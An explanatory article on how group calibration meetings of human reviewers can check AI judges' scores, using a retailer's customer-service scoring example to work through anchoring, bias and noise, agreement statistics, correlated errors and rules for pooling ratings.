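# Group Calibration Meetings as a Way to Oversee AI Judgements

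## What is a calibration meeting, and how would one oversee AI judgements?

In a calibration meeting, people who rate the same kind of thing compare their ratings of the same cases and adjust them to a common standard. Large employers hold these meetings before settling annual performance ratings, and customer-service centres hold them so that a recorded call gets the same score whoever listens to it. Research funders and examination boards have similar practices. Raters need these meetings because some are stricter than others. An article in the magazine Strategic Finance describes an employee whom one supervisor would rate 4 out of 5, a stricter one 3, and a more generous one 5. The 5 could bring a higher bonus and a promotion.

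Software now does some of this rating. An AI judge is an AI system whose output is a judgement, such as a score, a ranking, a flag or a decision about a case. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, began to offer customer-service centres automatic evaluation of up to 100% of their conversations (AWS, 2024). It announced in *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024) that generative AI could also fill in and submit the evaluation forms. Somebody has to check such scores. A reviewer working alone applies only their own standard, as a single manager does, so a panel of reviewers who compare their ratings might do better.

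### How the meeting runs

CU Boulder's *Performance Calibration*, a guide for managers, sets out a typical sequence for employee ratings. Each supervisor first rates staff alone. UNC Charlotte's *Calibration Quick Reference Guide* (2024) likewise asks supervisors for draft ratings before anyone meets. A human-resources officer then puts the whole department's ratings side by side, which shows, for instance, whether a supervisor gave everyone the same rating. Supervisors explain their ratings, especially the highest and lowest, and the others question them. Together they decide whether to keep or change each rating. The employee sees the result only after the supervisor has entered the final rating and someone has recorded the reason for any change.

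Customer-service centres run these meetings a little differently. In *Call Calibration*, a US government guide from 2012, all participants score the same five or six recorded calls on the same form. A facilitator asks them to explain their scores. A new team aims for scores within five points of one another, with a tighter target later. Everyone has heard the whole call, whereas most people in an employer's meeting know the employee less well than the supervisor does. Reviewing an AI judge is more like scoring a recorded call, because every reviewer can read exactly what the AI judge read.

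Suppose a retailer uses an AI judge to score each written answer to a customer from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for solving the problem, 25 for keeping to company policy and 15 for courtesy. Any answer below 60 triggers a follow-up call to the customer. This scheme is similar to real ones, such as the example in AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer now supports points-based scoring in performance evaluations* (2026), which gives both human and AI agents 40 points for resolving the problem, 20 for compliance and 10 for a proper greeting. A customer asks the retailer for a refund 45 days after buying a kettle. Company policy allows 30 days, so the agent politely refuses and offers a repair. The AI judge gives the answer 52.

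The AI's score of 52 takes the place of the supervisor's first rating. Three reviewers read the exchange and rate it blind, before seeing the AI's score or each other's. They give it 78, 74 and 55, and the facilitator puts all four numbers on the screen. The reviewer who gave 55 argues that the customer left without the refund. The other two reply that no agent could have granted it and that the repair was the best offer available. One of them proposes raising the score from 52 to 75, the panel agrees, and the record includes the old score, the new score and the reason.

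The blind rating differs from the employers' routine, where the committee usually starts from the supervisor's number. It guards against anchoring, in which a number seen first influences the judgement made afterwards. AWS's *Calibration sessions for performance evaluations*, a set of instructions for managers who score the same conversation in parallel, describes the same precaution, with the software turning off automatic scoring for the session.

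The AI gave the 52, so no one in the meeting can defend it as their own score. Some AI judges do provide a justification. The tool described in AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)* suggests an answer to a question on the form, points to the transcript passages behind it and lets the manager change the answer. Reviewers can check those passages, but a plausible justification doesn't guarantee that the score is right. A panel could also ask one reviewer to make the best case for the AI's score before the others vote to change it.

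### Correcting cases, reviewers or the judge

The kettle meeting could have had any of three purposes: to correct individual cases, to get the reviewers to apply the same standard, or to correct the AI judge or its scoring guide. Organisations often don't separate these purposes, and a meeting can succeed at one and fail at the others.

If the purpose is to correct individual cases, the meeting's product is the settled score of 75. With that score, the customer gets no pointless call and the agent's record is fair. A panel with this aim should pick the cases where a wrong score would do the most harm, and it succeeds when its settled scores are closer to the truth than the AI's. Employers' calibration meetings mostly work this way because each employee's pay depends on their rating.

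Bringing reviewers to one standard is a form of training, and the score of any particular answer hardly matters. *Call Calibration* states that participants need not agree on a final score, as long as they understand the criteria and apply them consistently to later calls. Old cases work well for this. AWS's calibration sessions can include a designated expert, and the final report shows how far each manager's answers were from the expert's. The training has worked if reviewers then rate new answers separately and their ratings are closer to each other's and to the expert's than before.

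Correcting the AI judge means changing how it scores future cases. In the kettle case, the scoring guide awards 60 points for solving the problem but doesn't cover requests that the agent must refuse, so the panel could add a rule and a worked example. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) used a similar procedure. Two raters with surgical knowledge scored 30 items on a five-point scale without seeing the AI's scores, and discussed every gap of two points or more. If both had independently given the same score and the AI had given a different one, the item was added to the scoring guide as a new example. Thirty items, five for each of six qualities, are too few to measure the judge's accuracy precisely, but enough to find examples that the guide lacks.

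Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, Google's advice to programmers, treats disagreement among reviewers as a sign of where the guide needs work. If one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours, an AI judge with the same guide will have no settled reading either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether five AI judges from three companies could be used to find and repair such ambiguities without people. A language model rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without using human ratings. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose by 0.069), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.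 The rewriting settled on one reading of each clause, but the procedure had no way to check whether the experts meant that reading, so someone who knows what the retailer wants has to supply the intended one.

### How a panel can agree and be wrong

Bias is error that pushes judgements in the same direction on average. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel ratings agree, and accuracy is how close a judgement is to the truth, or to the best available standard. Suppose an answer deserves 70 and three AI judges each score it five times.

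| AI judge | Five scores | Average | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 61, 59, 60 | 60 | −10 | 0.6 | 100.4 |
| B | 55, 85, 70, 62, 78 | 70 | 0 | 10.8 | 115.6 |
| C | 68, 71, 70, 72, 69 | 70 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The last column uses the identity that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Judges A and B are about equally bad by that measure, but only A is reliable. They need different remedies, because averaging corrects B, whose five scores average exactly 70, but not A, whose scores would still average 60 if there were a thousand of them. Noise is also harder to notice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told The Conversation that nobody can identify it in a single judgement, only in a set of them. For example, someone who saw only B's score of 70 would think B was a good judge.

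Real AI judges have both faults, noise and bias. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge which of two answers was better on each of 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict. This figure probably overstates the noise in everyday use, because the answers were closely matched and their order changed at random between runs, so some flips reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured that preference directly in 21 AI judges. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest score of 0.992 out of 1, yet its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between first and second place. Norman and colleagues had set the models to minimise randomness,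 which helps explain the high repeatability but does not reduce the bias.

People can make the same mistake. Three reviewers might score a warm, fluent answer 84, 85 and 86, which is excellent reliability, and all be wrong because the answer promises a refund within 60 days and none of them looked up the 30-day rule.

Adding more AI judges does not remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, and that ten of them carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges of legal reasoning agreed with one another on comprehensiveness more than three human annotators did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but they tracked the humans' average score only weakly. The humans disagreed so much that their average is itself an unreliable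 standard, so the result is better evidence that the AI judges share a pattern than that the pattern is mistaken. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, although the difference from the more lenient clinician was less clear.

A calibration meeting also risks producing agreement without accuracy, because agreement is easier to reach. The accuracy of its judgements can be measured only against something outside the meeting, such as the company's written policy, an expert's rating, or whether the customer had to write in again.

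### Three meanings of "calibration"

Researchers who study AI judges use the word "calibration" constantly, and they seldom mean a meeting.

In one technical sense, a judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the retailer's AI judge attaches "90% sure" to 1,000 of its pass-or-fail verdicts. About 900 should be correct, and if only 700 are, the judge is overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that AI judges' confidence significantly overstated their correctness. Trustworthy confidence figures help make good use of reviewers' time because, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) points out, they allow cheap models to handle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. But a judge can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still have poor judgement, for example if it is right only 60% of the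 time and always reports 60% confidence.

The other technical sense of calibration is rescaling an AI judge's scores to match a human scale. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) shows why this is useful. For example, a worker might rate five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 9, where 7 is good enough to use, while an AI judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the worker accepts three and the AI judge none. Across 33 versions of AI judges and thousands of real ratings, the share of work rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while workers with experience in the occupation rated 61.1% acceptable.

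The usual repair is to rescale the AI's scores with the formula new score = a + b × old score, where b is above zero. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) recommends choosing a and b so that the AI's average and spread match human scores on a fixed set of 32 conversations. If the retailer's AI judge averaged 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and its reviewers averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 15, then b would be 1.5 and a would be −12.5. The kettle answer would go from 52 to 65.5. That spares the customer the follow-up call, but it is still below the panel's 75 because the AI judge misread one criterion as well as being strict in general.

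Rescaling of this kind doesn't change the order of the answers, so an answer that the AI judge wrongly placed above a better one stays there. Lyu and Thompson found that rescaling removed most of the average bias, but the rescaled scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Part of the unexplained variation is noise in the ratings, since only one worker rated each response. Rescaling can also make scores harder to tell apart. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a more flexible curve to raise a strict AI jury's scores to the level of an expert panel's, but the top score was still 5, so the raised scores bunched together below it.

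### Where the comparison with employee ratings is weak

Managers have a stake in the ratings they give. Bol, De Aguiar and Lill (2025), in *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process*, studied 114 supervisors at a company in Brazil and found evidence that they were strategic about the information they shared with the calibration committee. An AI judge has no team to reward or career to protect, so a panel doesn't need to bargain with it or persuade it to share information. To the extent that employers' meetings work by restraining favouritism, their success is a poor guide to what a panel would add when the judge is an AI. Reviewers can still have a stake in the scores if they manage the agents whose answers they are scoring.

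An AI judge's errors also spread further than a supervisor's. Supervisors each have their own quirks, and one supervisor's leniency affects perhaps a dozen people, while an AI judge makes the same mistake wherever the same situation arises. If the retailer sends 20,000 answers a day and 5% of them are correct refusals, the fault in the kettle case lowers 1,000 scores a day. A panel that adjusts six of them leaves 994 wrong. The AI judge will then repeat the error the next day, whereas supervisors tend to take a committee's changes into account the next time they rate. Adding one line to the scoring guide might fix all 1,000 scores, but a mistaken panel could add a line that makes just as many wrong.

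A panel would also be able to review only a small sample of the judgements. *Call Calibration* suggests discussing five or six cases in a session of at least an hour. At that pace, discussing all of the retailer's answers would take more than 3,300 sessions a day. Which errors the panel could find would depend on how the sample was chosen.

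## How much can several reviewers gain over one?

Five reviewers who rate the same answer could have rated five different answers instead, so a panel is worth its time only if it makes each judgement considerably better. The gain depends mainly on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, averaging five ratings cuts the typical error by 55%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the typical error by only 23%. (All numbers about the retailer, its AI judge and its reviewers are invented illustrations.)

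### Why extra reviewers add less and less

Each reviewer's rating is the correct score plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero over many answers and have standard deviation σ, and any two reviewers' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing one reviewer's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, all the reviewers make the same error.

The variance of an average of n ratings is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, because every reviewer pairs with n − 1 others. This gives:

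variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose σ is 8 points. The average of five independent reviewers then has a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 8/√5, or 3.6 points. If r is 0.5, the second bracket equals 3 and the typical error is 6.2 points.

The effective number of reviewers is the number of fully independent reviewers who would give the same precision. An average of that many independent ratings has a variance of σ² divided by the effective number, and setting this equal to the expression above gives:

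effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, five reviewers count as 5/3, or about 1.67, independent reviewers. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel with r = 0.5 can exceed 2.

| Correlation of errors | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |

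Three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. An organisation may therefore gain more by making its reviewers less alike than by hiring more of them. Reviewers tend to make correlated errors if they had the same training or lack the same information, such as the retailer's 30-day rule.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated effective numbers for both AI judges and people. Both groups answered short questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Nine AI judges counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. Ten human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The human figure is probably too high, because a mistake that most annotators shared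 became the correct answer.

If all five independent reviewers are 6 points too lenient, averaging can't remove that bias, and the bias raises the typical error of their average from 3.6 points to 7.0.

These results affect whom to put on a panel. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues showed in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) that the best person to add can be a less skilled one who makes different errors. For example, if two reviewers each have a typical error of 8 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically off by 6.9 points. Replacing one of them with a reviewer whose typical error is 10 points, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the remaining reviewer's, reduces that to 6.4. Ideally the errors would be negatively correlated, so that one reviewer tends to score too high when the other scores too low.

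To replace the panel with its best reviewer, the retailer would need to know who that is. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that pooling is almost always better unless one can identify the best member for certain. In one of Kohli's tests, the best AI judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority of the nine only 77.7%, but identifying that judge required the answer key.

### Measuring agreement

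The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can look impressive when the reviewers have little in common. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 100 pass-or-fail verdicts from the AI judge. Each accepts 90 of them, and they agree on 86:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 83 | 7 | 90 |
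| First reviewer rejects | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two people who accepted 90% of verdicts at random would both accept 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

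Here that is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance agreement. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, describes two common ways of reading these values. In one, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" agreement. The other, from the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, is stricter and involves discounting conclusions based on values below 0.67.

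Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If the two reviewers had each accepted 50 verdicts and still agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that this effect became evident once one answer made up more than about 60% of cases. It also found that an alternative statistic, AC1, was much less affected. AC1 would be 0.83 for the retailer's table.

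The low kappa is informative for overseeing an AI judge, though. The two reviewers rejected 17 verdicts between them, but both rejected only three of these, which is a poor result if their job is to find the wrong ones. Comparing kappas across AI judges of different quality would be misleading, however, because a better judge makes fewer errors for reviewers to find, so kappa can fall even when the reviewers are just as skilled.

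Cohen's kappa works for two reviewers and counts every disagreement equally. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of reviewers and missing ratings, and it can take the size of a disagreement into account. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a points scale, it squares the difference, so ratings of 78 and 74 contribute 16 to the disagreement, and 78 and 55 contribute 529. For the retailer's 100 verdicts, alpha is 0.23, almost the same as kappa. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people agree on six out of ten yes-or-no items and alpha is only 0.095.

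For scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

intraclass correlation = variance between cases / (variance between cases + error variance)

If the correct scores of the retailer's answers have a standard deviation of 12 and the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 8, the intraclass correlation is 144 / (144 + 64), or 0.69. If the reviewers see only doubtful answers, whose correct scores have a standard deviation of 4, it drops to 16 / (16 + 64), or 0.20, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When zero may not be zero*, using real grant applications, that looking only at the better-rated ones can reduce the estimate to zero. A low intraclass correlation from a panel that sees only borderline cases is therefore weak evidence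 that the panel reviews poorly.

The "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation ignores constant differences in strictness between reviewers, while the "absolute agreement" version counts them as disagreement. If one reviewer always scores exactly 10 points below another, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute agreement version is lower. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, since a gap between them shows that some reviewers are systematically stricter than others. Comparing the two versions can't reveal a bias that all the reviewers share.

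### Why reliability can't separate shared truth from shared error

The average of several ratings is more reliable than one rating. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much, starting from R, the reliability of a single reviewer:

reliability of the average of n reviewers = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

An intraclass correlation of 0.69 for one of the retailer's reviewers rises to 0.92 for the average of five. Grant reviewers are less reliable individually. Erosheva and colleagues put the reliability of scores for applications to the US National Institutes of Health at 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take eight reviewers.

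The Spearman-Brown formula has the same denominator as the effective number of reviewers, but a high correlation raises the reliability it predicts and lowers the effective number. The two correlations measure different things. The effective number uses r, the correlation between reviewers' errors, while Spearman-Brown uses R, the correlation between their ratings, and counts everything the ratings have in common as truth.

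Shared errors also make ratings similar, however. Suppose the retailer's reviewers all tend to overrate long answers. Their ratings then have three sources of variance: real differences in quality, the shared error about length, and each reviewer's own errors. Here are two explanations of the same set of ratings, on the simplifying assumption that length has nothing to do with quality:

| | No shared error | Large shared error |
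|---|---|---|
| Variance from real quality | 100 | 40 |
| Variance from shared errors | 0 | 60 |
| Variance from each reviewer's own errors | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability of one reviewer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of the average of five | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share of the average's variance that reflects real quality | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The reliability figures are identical in both columns, so only a comparison with an outside standard can decide between them.

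Discussion can raise agreement without raising accuracy, so agreement statistics are useful only if the retailer calculates them from blind ratings collected before the meeting.

### When reviewers see the AI's score first

If the reviewers in the kettle case had seen the AI's 52 first, it would probably have pulled their ratings down. A simple model of anchoring gives the AI's score a weight w, between 0 and 1:

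rating = w × AI's score + (1 − w) × the reviewer's own blind rating

If w is 0.6, the reviewer who scored the kettle answer 78 would have scored it 62. That weight is an illustration, but *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated similar weights, 0.65 and 0.55, for forecasters who saw recommendations from two kinds of AI.

Every reviewer sees the same AI score, so averaging does nothing to reduce its error. Only the reviewers' own errors shrink. If the AI is off by a points and the reviewers' blind ratings are unbiased and independent, then:

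mean squared error = w²a² + (1 − w)²σ² / n

The table gives the typical errors, in points, when w is 0.6 and σ is 8.

| | AI off by 10 points | AI off by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score left alone | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| One reviewer who sees the AI's score | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Five reviewers who see the AI's score | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| One blind reviewer | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Average of five blind reviewers | 3.6 | 3.6 |

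When the AI is off by 10 points, adding four anchored reviewers only reduces the typical error from 6.8 to 6.2, because 6 points of it come from the AI's score and remain however many people join. With blind rating, adding four reviewers reduces the error from 8.0 to 3.6.

Anchoring correlates the reviewers' errors. If the AI is typically off by 10 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors of any two anchored reviewers have a correlation of 0.78, and a panel of five counts as only 1.2 independent reviewers. (If the AI were always 10 points too low, the retailer could add 10 to its scores.) *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) offers some experimental support for treating a common anchor as especially harmful. The average bias of a group's first-round judgements predicted members' later errors more strongly (coefficient 0.59) than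 each member's own initial bias did (0.16). The anchor in that experiment came from the group, not from an AI.

When the AI is off by only 3 points, the pull of its score helps. Five anchored reviewers have a typical error of 2.3, against 3.6 for five blind ones. But a single anchored reviewer has a typical error of 3.7. Leaving the AI's score alone would be better than having one anchored reviewer adjust it or replacing it with the average of five blind ratings.

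Two practical rules follow from the model:

- **Whether to adjust at all.** One anchored reviewer improves the AI's scores if they are off by more than 4 points and makes them worse otherwise. For five anchored reviewers the threshold is 1.8 points. If blind ratings replace the AI's score entirely, the thresholds are 8 points for one reviewer and 3.6 for five.
- **Whether to show the AI's score first.** A lone reviewer does better by seeing it unless the AI is off by more than about 12 points. For a panel of five, the limit is only about 5.5. A larger panel has more independent information to lose.

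The retailer can estimate the AI's typical error from a sample that an expert has scored, though it can't know the error on a particular answer. It could then collect blind ratings and combine their average with the AI's score. The best weight for the AI's score is (σ²/n) / (a² + σ²/n). With five reviewers, that is 0.11 for an AI that is typically off by 10 points and 0.59 for one that is typically off by 3, and the resulting errors are 3.4 and 2.3. So blind rating followed by weighting matches the anchored panel when the AI is good and avoids most of the damage when it is poor. But rating an answer from scratch takes longer than glancing at a score and agreeing with it.

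The model leaves out some ways reviewers might use an AI's score well. A reviewer might reread an answer because the score was surprising, or read the AI's justification and find a sentence that everyone had missed. If reviewers could give the AI more weight when it was right and less when it was wrong, seeing the score would help more than the table suggests.

### Combining yes-or-no verdicts

Some AI judges give verdicts, such as whether an answer broke company policy, instead of scores. A panel of reviewers can't average a yes and a no, so it needs a rule for deciding when to challenge the AI's verdict.

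If three independent reviewers each catch 70% of the AI's wrong verdicts and mistakenly flag 10% of its right ones, a majority rule catches 78% of the wrong verdicts. The probability that all three flag a wrong verdict is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. If one flag is enough, the panel misses an error only when all three reviewers miss it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. The last two columns show each rule's results for 1,000 verdicts, of which 50 are wrong.

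| Rule | Errors caught | False alarms | Wrong verdicts caught, out of 50 | Right verdicts flagged, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 |
| All three must flag | 34% | 0.1% | 17 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 78% | 3% | 39 | 27 |
| Any one of three | 97% | 27% | 49 | 257 |

The majority rule catches more errors than a single reviewer and raises fewer false alarms. Letting any one reviewer flag a case catches about ten more errors than the majority rule but raises about 230 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be when the AI judge screens for threats of violence but probably not when it grades politeness.

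The retailer could let any one reviewer's flag put a case on the agenda, but require a majority to overturn the verdict after discussion. The agenda would then hold 306 cases. *Call Calibration* suggests five or six cases an hour, so the panel would need about 55 hour-long sessions. If only cases flagged by a majority in the blind verdicts went on the agenda, it would hold 66 cases and take about 12 sessions.

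Majority voting exaggerates whatever most reviewers tend to do. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority of independent voters becomes more accurate as the group grows if each voter is right more than half the time. The effect reverses for subtle errors that most reviewers miss. If each reviewer catches only 40% of them, a majority of three catches 35%, while the any-flag rule still catches 78%. A panel looking for such errors should therefore not require a majority before it takes a closer look.

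All these figures assume independent reviewers. Suppose instead that one error in five involves a rule that nobody on the panel knows, so every reviewer misses it, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but the any-flag rule now catches 80% of errors instead of 97%, and adding reviewers with the same knowledge gap would not help. Even when all nine of Kohli's AI judges agreed, their verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time in one test, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

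The AI judge can also have its own vote. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently and, if they disagree, a second person decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three but often needs only two judgements. They simulated the procedure using more than 41,000 existing human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. The independent procedure was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

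The procedure was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. In those cases, the procedure was about 10 points more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate, which is a weakness for oversight. It also accepts the wrong answer whenever the AI and the first person make the same mistake. An organisation that mainly wants accurate decisions might choose this procedure, but one that mainly wants to find the AI's errors would do better to re-examine any case in which even one person objects.

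### Mean, median and weighted pooling

The three blind ratings of the kettle answer were 78, 74 and 55. Their mean is 69 and their median, the middle value, is 74. The mean uses the size of every rating, so it is more precise when errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. For five reviewers who each have a typical error of 8 points, the mean is typically off by 3.6 points and the median by 4.3.

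The median is safer than the mean when a rating might be wildly wrong. If five reviewers intend to give 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 but one types 8 instead of 80, the mean drops from 80 to 65.6, while the median drops only to 79. The median also limits how much a reviewer with a stake in the result can change it. Suppose two reviewers give an answer 50 and 55, and the agent's manager thinks it deserves 70. The mean is 58, below the retailer's threshold of 60 for a follow-up call. The manager can raise the mean to 68 by giving 100 instead, but the median stays at 55.

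*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) examines how pooling rules can produce inconsistent results or reward strategic voting. It concludes that the median does better overall than averaging, though the median can also have these problems. It opens with an example from the statistician Francis Galton, in which about 800 people guessed an animal's weight and the median guess was remarkably close. A drawback of using the median in a calibration meeting is that if the reviewer who gave 55 had noticed a broken promise that the others missed, the median wouldn't reflect how serious it was. An outlying rating is therefore a good reason to ask the reviewer for an explanation before pooling the ratings.

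If some reviewers are known to be better than others, a weighted average can give them more influence. For independent, unbiased reviewers, the best weights are inversely proportional to each reviewer's error variance. If one reviewer has a typical error of 4 points and two others have typical errors of 8, their simple average is typically off by 4.0 points, no better than the first reviewer alone. Weights of 4, 1 and 1 reduce the typical error to 3.3 points.

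The retailer could estimate these weights by mixing in seeded cases, which have an agreed correct answer and which reviewers can't tell from ordinary ones. But ten seeded cases per reviewer are too few, because an error variance estimated from ten cases is typically off by about 45%. A panel also shouldn't decide during the meeting whose opinion to trust. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews research and reports that people like to evaluate and select opinions, but rarely beat simple averaging when they do. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default until the retailer has a substantial record for each reviewer.

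For verdicts, the Dawid-Skene method, which Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each reviewer's error rates without needing correct answers. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each reviewer's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate how often that reviewer catches errors and how often they raise false alarms.
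3. Use those rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer in every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional answers, until the results stop changing.

Step 3 can overrule a majority. Suppose 20% of the AI's verdicts are wrong. One careful reviewer flags 90% of the wrong verdicts and 2% of the right ones, while two weaker reviewers each flag 60% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones. If only the careful reviewer flags a verdict, the probability that it is wrong and gets this pattern of flags is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288, and the probability that it is right and gets this pattern is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0102. The verdict therefore has a 74% chance of being wrong, even though two of the three reviewers accepted it.

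The method suits a large set of verdicts by the same few reviewers, especially if they make different kinds of mistakes. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered the correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The study's annotators were simulated, and their errors were independent, as the method assumes. With Kohli's AI judges, whose errors were correlated, it scored slightly below majority voting on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly above it on another (89.5% against 88.7%).

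Correlated errors are a problem because the method estimates each reviewer's accuracy from how often they agree with the others. If two reviewers both wrongly believe that the retailer allows 60 days for refunds, their shared mistakes count as agreement, and the method may rate them as more accurate than a third reviewer who knows the rule. Having some known answers can reduce this risk. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, started the procedure from 400 human-labelled cases instead of majority verdicts.

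Dawid-Skene suits the retailer's scores from 0 to 100 poorly. It sorts cases into a fixed set of categories, and *AGORA* (2026) shows that this model is wrong when quality varies continuously. It also helps little when a panel discusses six answers and then disbands, because six cases provide almost no information about anyone's error rates. For such a small panel, the mean or median of the blind ratings is a better starting point.

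## What do calibration meetings do to performance ratings?

Calibration meetings usually make supervisors' ratings more consistent and less generous. It is harder to tell whether they make the ratings more accurate, because employers rarely have an independent measure of how well somebody did the job.

### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Employees' performance ratings can depend more on the rater than on the employee's performance. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed ratings of 2,350 managers in one data set and 2,142 in another. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. Having several raters made it possible to separate raters' personal tendencies from managers' performance. The personal tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation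 in one data set and 53% in the other, and performance for only 21% and 25%. Most of the rest was random error.

Raters are more consistent with themselves than with each other. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies and found an average reliability of 0.52 between supervisors rating the same employee's overall performance. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging two supervisors' ratings would raise that to 0.68. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used 132 samples and a method that keeps large studies from dominating the result. It found an average of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and recommended using job-specific figures instead of one overall average.

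Researchers disagree about whether all variation between raters is error. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, give the example of one supervisor who sees an employee dealing with clients and another who sees the same employee managing logistics. Both ratings might be right even if they differ. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* makes a similar argument about bosses, peers and subordinates, whose ratings may reflect different but equally valid views of the same person.

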